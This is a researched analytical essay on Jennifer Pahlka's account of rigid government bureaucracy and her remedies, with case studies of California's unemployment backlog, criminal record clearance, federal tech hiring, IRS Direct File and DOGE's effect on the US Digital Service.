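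Most of the stuck claims had failed an identity check. In one week of August, about 60,000 claims arrived online each day, and the software sent 24,000 of them to staff, who had never completed more than 2,400 a day. A claim could fail because the applicant gave a middle initial and the Social Security Administration had no middle name on file. The task force wanted the department to switch off such checks until it had better software. Officials thought it was wrong to relax fraud controls during a surge in applications, and delayed. The task force believed the delay sent hundreds of thousands more claims to staff.

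Staff judged only 804 of 183,167 cases from May to July to involve impostors, or 0.44 percent (Richardson and Pahlka's report misprints this as .04 percent). Appeal judges reversed about half of the identity decisions that reached them. But LAist reports that the state lost as much as $32 billion to fraud, by the highest estimate, and paid about 5 million workers late. The task force had warned that a criminal with a stolen Social Security number could pass the automatic check without any human review. The losses fit the task force's claim that the checks were stopping the wrong people, but they also suggest that officials had good reason to fear fraud.

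On the task force's advice, the department bought the identity service ID.me and stopped taking new claims for two weeks while it installed the software. By October 7, the department had cleared about 250,000 claims, according to KALW's *California's Unemployment Backlog Shrinks To 1.3 Million* (2020). California Globe's *EDD Unemployment Backlog Falls Below 1 Million* reports that the backlog fell from 1.56 million to 946,000 in just over a month.

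It is hard to say how much of this was due to ID.me, because the department was also moving experienced staff back to processing claims. The task force estimated that the new software would still leave about 6,000 claims a day for staff to handle, well over twice the most they had ever handled in a day. The State Auditor warned in January 2021 that some of the department's adjustments depended on suspending critical requirements, and that the backlog could grow again.

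Legislators, whose offices were overwhelmed with calls, proposed new mandates in the middle of the crisis. One would have required the department to serve people in more languages. Pahlka told WBUR that she supported the aim, but the law already required this and the department was breaking it. Translating the application would not have helped much either, since even fluent English speakers couldn't understand it. Still, the need for language help was real, as staff had to get a manager's approval each time they used their telephone interpreting service.

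The department had been counting on a new computer system. Pahlka writes in a 2024 essay that the department had been working on the procurement for eleven years when she arrived. Her report with Richardson says the department was three years into gathering requirements, with no contractor chosen and no code written, so the longer figure may include earlier attempts. Staff repeatedly told the task force that improvements to forms were on hold because the new system would handle them.

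The task force recommended restarting that project in smaller pieces. California has since begun a replacement effort, EDDNext, with what the Santa Monica Daily Press calls a "10-figure budget." New software alone wouldn't shorten the 800-page manual. In KQED's *Inside California’s Billion-Dollar Bet to Overhaul Its Embattled Unemployment System*, Pahlka says she has no instant solution to the state's problems but knows its current approach isn't working.

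### Other sources of strictness

In Pahlka's account, lawmakers write flexible laws, and cautious officials make them rigid. But sometimes the law is strict to begin with. When John Koskinen ran the IRS, he told Congress, "I didn't write the tax laws, you did." California's regulations set out its identity checks in some detail, and the task force said the state would have to change them.

A state agency can also read rules more flexibly than the federal government allows. Early in the pandemic, the California department stopped asking claimants to certify each week that they were still eligible. The US Department of Labor disagreed with this reading of the rules for a new federal program and ordered regular certification.

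Courts are another source of rigidity. An agency that expects a lawsuit over an environmental review has a sound reason to make the review longer. It is hard to tell from the outside whether an official fears a judge or a boss, so the best evidence for the cascade comes from cases with no serious legal threat. The service bus is one, since nobody was likely to sue the Air Force for dropping it. Richardson and Pahlka also describe "policy myths," unhelpful practices that staff wrongly believe state or federal rules require. They call these extremely common but don't count them.

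Rules don't always get stricter as they move down the hierarchy, which is a harder problem for the theory. The department that held up claims over a middle initial was also ignoring, according to the task force, a state law on making websites usable for people with disabilities. It stayed under the federal limit on improper payments year after year but never met the federal target for paying people on time. It had a team to look for overpayments but none to look for underpayments.

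Pahlka's point about blame can explain this pattern if officials are blamed mainly for fraud. But then the number of levels matters less than what officials expect to be blamed for, and more flexible laws won't change much while those expectations stay the same.

*A Theory of Bureaucracy*, by the economist Anthony Downs (1964), allows for both outcomes. Downs argues that officials interpret orders to their own benefit as they pass them down. Over many levels, the distortions can add up until the people at the bottom are doing things unrelated to what the people at the top wanted. The direction of the distortion depends on the official. "Climbers" want power, income and prestige, while "conservers" want security and convenience and so resist change. Pahlka's compliance officers behave like conservers, and so does Kevin with his concrete boat.

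Downs also observed that bureaus develop more and more rules as they age, which is close to Pahlka's idea of layering. Lynne Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *The Rigidity Cycle and the Pacing Problem*, connects Pahlka's work to the "rigidity cycle" in Downs's 1967 book *Inside Bureaucracy*, although she took her summary of the cycle from ChatGPT. Pahlka adds a detailed account of how approvals and copied documents turn caution into delay. Downs is more forgiving of the rules, because he considered extensive rules a rational response to the difficulty of deciding and communicating in a large organization, so removing them would have drawbacks too.

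### The prediction about AI

Pahlka's 2024 essay predicted that safeguards on government's own use of AI would harden in the same way. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for public consultation, studies of how AI would affect different groups, and ways for people to appeal an AI's decision or opt out. She found these reasonable on paper. But the Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and a literal reader could conclude that it must now let people opt out. If agencies modeled consultation on ordinary federal rulemaking, it alone would take four years on average. One health policymaker had already told researchers that certain programs sending in data could not use "algorithms." Somebody corrected the mistake, which would have ruled out basic mathematical analysis. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, too soon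 to test her prediction properly. That April, the White House budget office replaced its guidance to agencies with a memo that still requires testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses of AI.

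## The proposed remedies and how they have fared

California's regulations required some of the identity checks that delayed unemployment claims, so officials couldn't simply drop them. Pahlka wants the people who run such systems to help lawmakers write the rules. She also wants government to launch services before they can handle every case, hire people for their skills, judge agencies by results, and remove old mandates before adding new ones.

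### Writing laws with the people who will carry them out

Pahlka's main evidence for involving implementers early is the contrast between two California measures. Software could find the convictions eligible under Proposition 64, which covered marijuana, but not those eligible under Proposition 47, which covered theft.

The measures are more alike than this suggests, because both relied on petitions. Proposition 47, as printed in the State of California's *Text of Proposed Laws*, reduced several felonies to misdemeanors, including thefts where the value "does not exceed" $950. People still serving a sentence could petition the court for a new one, and those who had finished could apply to have the felony relabeled. Both groups had three years to file, or longer if they could show good cause. Under Proposition 64, a person serving a sentence "may petition" if the new law would have made the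 offense a lesser one or no offense at all, according to the section reproduced in the Sacramento County District Attorney's *California Penal Code § 11361.8* (2019).

The records differed. California Courts' *Marijuana conviction relief (Proposition 64)* lists four sections of the Health and Safety Code that cover possession, cultivation, possession for sale and transport, and software can search for a section number. But a theft record might show only that someone stole a camera, Pahlka told Scola in *Why government's still struggling with digital, with Jen Pahlka*. Proposition 64's drafters may have been lucky, since they also left each person to ask for relief.

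Few people applied for relief. More than three years after the vote, Code for America estimated that only 3 percent of those eligible had received it. That would still be thousands of people, so Pahlka's figure of 23 applicants in the first year may come from a single county. The legislature passed a second law, AB 1793, which appears in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). It required the state's Department of Justice to search its own database by July 2019 and gave prosecutors another year to object. The courts had until March 2023, more than six years after the vote, to clear the convictions nobody had challenged.

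Los Angeles County used Code for America's software to identify about 66,000 convictions for a judge to dismiss, some from as far back as 1961. The total for five pilot counties passed 85,000. Comstock's later reported that half of California's counties had used the tool. But the people convicted got relief because a new law and willing prosecutors removed the need to apply for it.

Pahlka told Scola that you "literally can't automate" relief under Proposition 47. She is right about the thefts, but the measure also covered simple drug possession. California Courts' *Record cleaning* lists those offenses under three sections of the code, with no dollar limit, so software could at least have picked out the likely cases.

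An expert on the databases could have warned the drafters that decades of old theft records lacked prices, but couldn't have added them. The drafters would still have had to choose between making everyone apply and reducing every old theft conviction unless a prosecutor showed that the goods were worth more than $950. The second option would reach far more people, including some who had stolen more than the limit. Choosing between the two is a political decision, and a good adviser would have told the drafters that they were making one.

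Code for America has since advised officials in Michigan and Cook County, Illinois, before they wrote their laws. In California, the Alliance for Safety and Justice (2026), an advocacy group, reports that the state now automatically clears eligible records dating back to 1973. Record clearance is therefore probably the clearest success for any of Pahlka's remedies.

### Launching at 85 percent

Pahlka thinks a new program should open once it can handle about 85 percent of cases. Staff would handle the rest while programmers gradually extend the software. According to Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who reviewed the book for Jotwell, Pahlka argues that government's finished systems fail so many people that it already launches in stages without admitting it.

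The 2022 website for free COVID tests followed this approach. Each address could order a limited number of tests, but the Postal Service's records sometimes listed an apartment building as one address, so the first resident to order blocked everyone else in the building. Mail carriers knew about the separate apartments and had been working around the bad records. The team added a short appeal form, and staff reviewed the submissions. Tushnet says the process also cleaned up about two-thirds of the residential address database.

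The 85 percent rule works only if there are enough staff to handle the other 15 percent. If software had handled 85 percent of the online claims California's unemployment department was receiving in August 2020, about 9,000 a day would still have gone to staff, nearly four times the most they had ever completed in a day. A department in that position needs a higher threshold, simpler rules or many more trained people.

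Tushnet worries that if a program works for 90 percent of people, the other 10 percent probably have demographic characteristics in common, and she writes that governments have seldom gone back to fix such programs for them. The COVID site gives her some support, because Pahlka acknowledges that the appeals fell more heavily on people with lower incomes. Pahlka also told Statecraft that a staged launch of healthcare.gov would have left out a small group of eligible immigrants at first.

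But the COVID team did go back. It could see the problem because the people left out could report it quickly. The veterans who couldn't open the VA's old form had no quick way to report that, and officials mistook their silence for lack of interest. An early launch is therefore much safer if the agency counts the people it turns away and sets aside money to serve them. Tushnet's own position is similar. She wants overseers to check whether the program works, and she wants teams to have the flexibility to keep working for the remaining 10 percent.

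She also thinks Pahlka gives too little attention to removing eligibility rules, for example by sending money to everyone with children. This would simplify some of the worst forms described in the book. Without an asset test, nobody would need to ask about burial plots. The COVID tests were already open to everyone, which helps explain why ordering took seconds, but the site still ran into trouble over its one limit, the number of tests per address. Medicare covers nearly all older Americans, yet it ended up with nine definitions of a group of doctors because the complexity was in how doctors are paid. Universal benefits also cost more, and only legislators can decide to pay for them.

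### Hiring people who can do the work

In 2017, 17-year-old Jack Cable won a Pentagon contest to find security flaws in its software. *DDS* (Brady, Carter and Ellsworth, 2019) tells the story from the side of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, without naming him. He had reported 30 separate vulnerabilities and beaten 600 other hackers. The team then spent eight months and about 200 hours of staff time trying to hire him.

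Personnel staff rejected his résumé twice because they couldn't match the programming tools he listed to the general language of the job requirements. He expanded it to five pages, and a reviewer decided he qualified for a grade paying less than $16 an hour. The team sent a memo explaining how his experience met the requirements, but the personnel office refused to accept it, even though federal guidance encouraged using outside experts. Senior Pentagon leaders finally ordered the office to hire him, using his original one-page résumé.

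Pahlka writes that someone advised Cable to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply. Brady and colleagues describe this as the team's own joke, based on a rule that counted work as a computer sales representative as relevant experience. The joke may have become advice as people retold the story. Either way, the case illustrates the cascade of rigidity, because no law required the personnel office to turn him down.

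The remedy is to let people who know the job assess the applicants. In 2019 the U.S. Digital Service (USDS) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, tested this at two agencies. Experts helped write the qualifications, then reviewed résumés and interviews before anyone counted as qualified. USDS's *Changing how the government hires technical talent* reports that they passed only 11 percent of applicants at the Interior Department and 22 percent at Health and Human Services. Yet the agencies selected 13 and 7 people, respectively, more than in the earlier hiring rounds used for comparison. USDS's *Round One Pilots* adds that managers made their first choices within 11 to 16 days of getting the list, compared with a government-wide average of 37.

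These are promising results from a small trial. They show that managers were more willing to hire from the experts' lists, but not how well the new employees did their jobs. The method also takes experts away from their other work.

Pahlka told Statecraft that agencies could adopt skills-based hiring without any new law, but it was spreading slowly because leaders hadn't made it a priority. Congress still passed the *Chance to Compete Act of 2024* (2024), which directs agencies to hire for skills rather than degrees. Four months later, Madison and Menchaca (2025) found in *Beyond the checkbox* that the vast majority of federal hiring still relied on applicants' ratings of themselves.

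The Trump administration has since taken up much of this agenda. OPM says it has ended the use of self-ratings, and in March 2026 it expanded standard tests to cover nearly all jobs on the main federal pay scale. These tests measure general skills, so they would not necessarily have helped a personnel officer understand Cable's résumé. The administration's hiring plan also calls for experts to review résumés and interviews. Tests of specific job skills are harder to introduce, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Elevates Tech Over Reading Skills For New Hires* describes them as notoriously expensive. Agencies have until the end of 2027 to make the change. OPM has limited its 2026 evaluations to describing how the plan is going, so it is too early to say whether agencies are hiring better people.

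Pahlka also wants it to be easier to fire civil servants. *The How We Need Now* (Pahlka and Greenway, 2024), a reform agenda that builds on the book, lists "Hire the right people and fire the wrong ones" as its first proposal. But she opposed Schedule F, President Trump's plan to strip many of them of job protections, and compared it to setting off a nuclear bomb.

### Changing what overseers ask for

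A congressional office once asked Pahlka how it could force an agency to perform better. She replied that Congress had been giving the agency orders for decades without improving it, and suggested that the staff ask what was getting in its way. The obstacle turned out to be that the agency had to decide far in advance how much to spend on each project. Pahlka proposed a working capital fund to give the agency some flexibility, and the staff agreed.

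Pahlka says an agency can have unlimited mandates but not unlimited priorities. She wants overseers to spend less time checking whether a team kept to its plan and more time asking what it has learned from users. Tushnet quotes her as saying that, for officials under the present system, data is "a stick to beat them with," which gives them little reason to collect it.

This kind of oversight would be harder to do well. A legislator can easily check whether a team met a deadline, but a failing team can always say it learned a lot. Overseers would need a measure the team can't choose, such as how many applicants finish the form or how long they wait for an answer.

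Removing old mandates is also difficult because, as Tushnet points out, other systems often depend on an old category, and abolishing it in one place can cause trouble elsewhere. *Eating Policy*, the newsletter by Pahlka and Menchaca, argues for repealing the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law that VA staff believed stopped them from talking to veterans. Congress passed the act to protect the public from needless forms, so repealing it would require a better way to do that.

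### Who answers for a decision made low down

These remedies would give more power to unelected people. Pahlka answers that they would use it to carry out what elected representatives had decided. In the present system, she argues, many people can add requirements but nobody can decide how the program should work, so the public's representatives don't get what they voted for. She thinks good product management can improve "representation and voice," because the person in charge of a service listens to its users.

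This is a good argument for having someone decide, but it doesn't cover what should happen when that person decides badly. Natalie Kates's work on Medicare's definitions of a group could have changed what some doctors earned, and a doctor who lost money would want to know whom to complain to. The COVID site is a partial model. The team made a rule, people could appeal it quickly, and the appeals helped correct the records behind it. A named official, a published reason and a way to appeal would make many small decisions easier to defend.

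Courts might still object. Tushnet suggests drafting a law that explicitly lets agencies revise how they carry out a policy as they learn, but she expects it would be painful to watch judges deal with it. The risk has grown since the book came out, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The ruling matters most for decisions about who qualifies or how much they get. Few people will sue because a form has fewer questions, so implementers probably have more legal room to fix forms than rules.

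### Direct File

The IRS seemed to do almost everything Pahlka recommends with Direct File, its free tool for filing taxes online. It assembled its own development team and opened the tool in 2024 to a limited group of taxpayers, who successfully filed about 141,000 returns. In a user survey Pahlka cites, 90 percent rated the tool excellent or above average, and 86 percent said it had increased their trust in the IRS. These scores are high for a tax agency, but they come from people who chose to try the tool and had taxes simple enough for it.

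Pahlka contrasts this with the Education Department's new student aid form, launched in the same filing season. The department lost track of 70,000 emails in which undocumented parents had sent proof of income, and some students couldn't get their aid offers in time to enroll. She believes the department's leaders focused on the politics of student loans while the IRS built up its ability to deliver.

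Direct File expanded to 25 states in 2025 and took in nearly 300,000 returns. That November the IRS told the states it would not offer the tool in 2026. The Trump administration said too few people had used it to justify its cost, and that private companies could do the job better. Tax software companies had opposed Direct File from the start.

Direct File's numbers were low partly because it launched in stages. Journalists had already called Pahlka to ask why the IRS was serving so few people. A service that starts small has few users to defend it, and opponents can point to its cost per user before that cost has had time to fall. Healthcare.gov survived a far worse launch, partly because millions of people soon depended on it and a law required it to exist. Direct File is good evidence that Pahlka's methods can produce a service people like, but its end supports Stapp's objection that implementation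 can't overcome political opposition.

### DOGE and the US Digital Service

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Pahlka welcomed DOGE's ambition and agreed with some of its stated goals, including more technical skill inside government and less dependence on contractors. FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government efficacy* quotes her as saying that DOGE was "moving the Overton window" on how fast and how far government can change, meaning that it was shifting the range of ideas people take seriously.

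She objected to how DOGE went about it, telling Fortune (2025) that its approach was "very indiscriminate" and could harm people who rely on programs such as Medicaid. In the original interview with KFF Health News, she said that governments which don't transform responsibly and quickly enough are "inviting irresponsible transformation," and hoped this would push governors and mayors to act. *Eating Policy* later made the more practical criticism that lasting change comes from rewriting rules and procedures and "not just ignoring them." The next administration or a judge can still enforce a rule that officials have ignored.

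The technical staff Pahlka had spent years recruiting were among the first to leave. The administration dismissed about 40 people from the renamed service in February 2025, and 21 more resigned on February 25, saying they would not "carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions." Days later the General Services Administration closed 18F, another in-house technology team, which had worked on Direct File. Across government, resignation offers, early retirements and layoffs removed tens of thousands of workers. These cuts removed people quickly, but they were not based on whether people were good at the work, as Pahlka proposes.

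Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, said in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized body. Trump's order had set its temporary organization to end on July 4, 2026. As of late 2026, the unit Pahlka helped found has lost much of its original staff, but the hiring method it developed has become part of federal policy.

### The Recoding America Fund

In October 2025 Pahlka helped launch the Recoding America Fund, a nonprofit that aims to spend $120 million over six years on improving federal and state government. Its goals, which closely follow the book, are better hiring, staff free to do useful work, technology that suits its purpose, and programs that change as officials learn. Arnold Ventures and the Packard Foundation were among the early backers, but the fund still had to raise much of the money when it opened. It recruited former staff from both parties and avoided criticizing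 DOGE.

Michael Leahy, Maryland's former chief information officer, welcomed the fund but wanted more detail on which problems it would tackle. He noted that people disagree about who the "right" people are and what the "right" work is. Robert Gordon, who leads the fund's work with states, said the answer would depend on each governor's priorities. That is sensible for an organization that needs to work with both parties, but the fund then has little to say to a governor who wants a program to be hard to use.

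One of the fund's first projects is a $10 million round of grants in 2026 with the Center for Civic Futures, another nonprofit, to improve benefits programs such as Medicaid and SNAP. StateScoop's *Can AI reshape how states manage vendors?* reports that early ideas can receive up to $500,000 and projects ready for real-world trials up to $2 million, with awards due in September. The center is focusing on AI tools for caseworkers and applicants, while the fund is focusing on the obstacles to using them. For instance, some states can't access the code they paid a contractor to write.

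The need comes partly from the 2025 budget law, which added reporting requirements to benefits programs, so states have to change their computer systems whether or not they are ready. Gordon says they still buy software as if they were building a bridge, and then depend on the contractor for everything, including advice on what they should be paying. He hopes AI will help them check contractors' work at much lower cost. The grants are small compared with what states already spend. California alone has budgeted at least a hundred times that amount for its new unemployment system.
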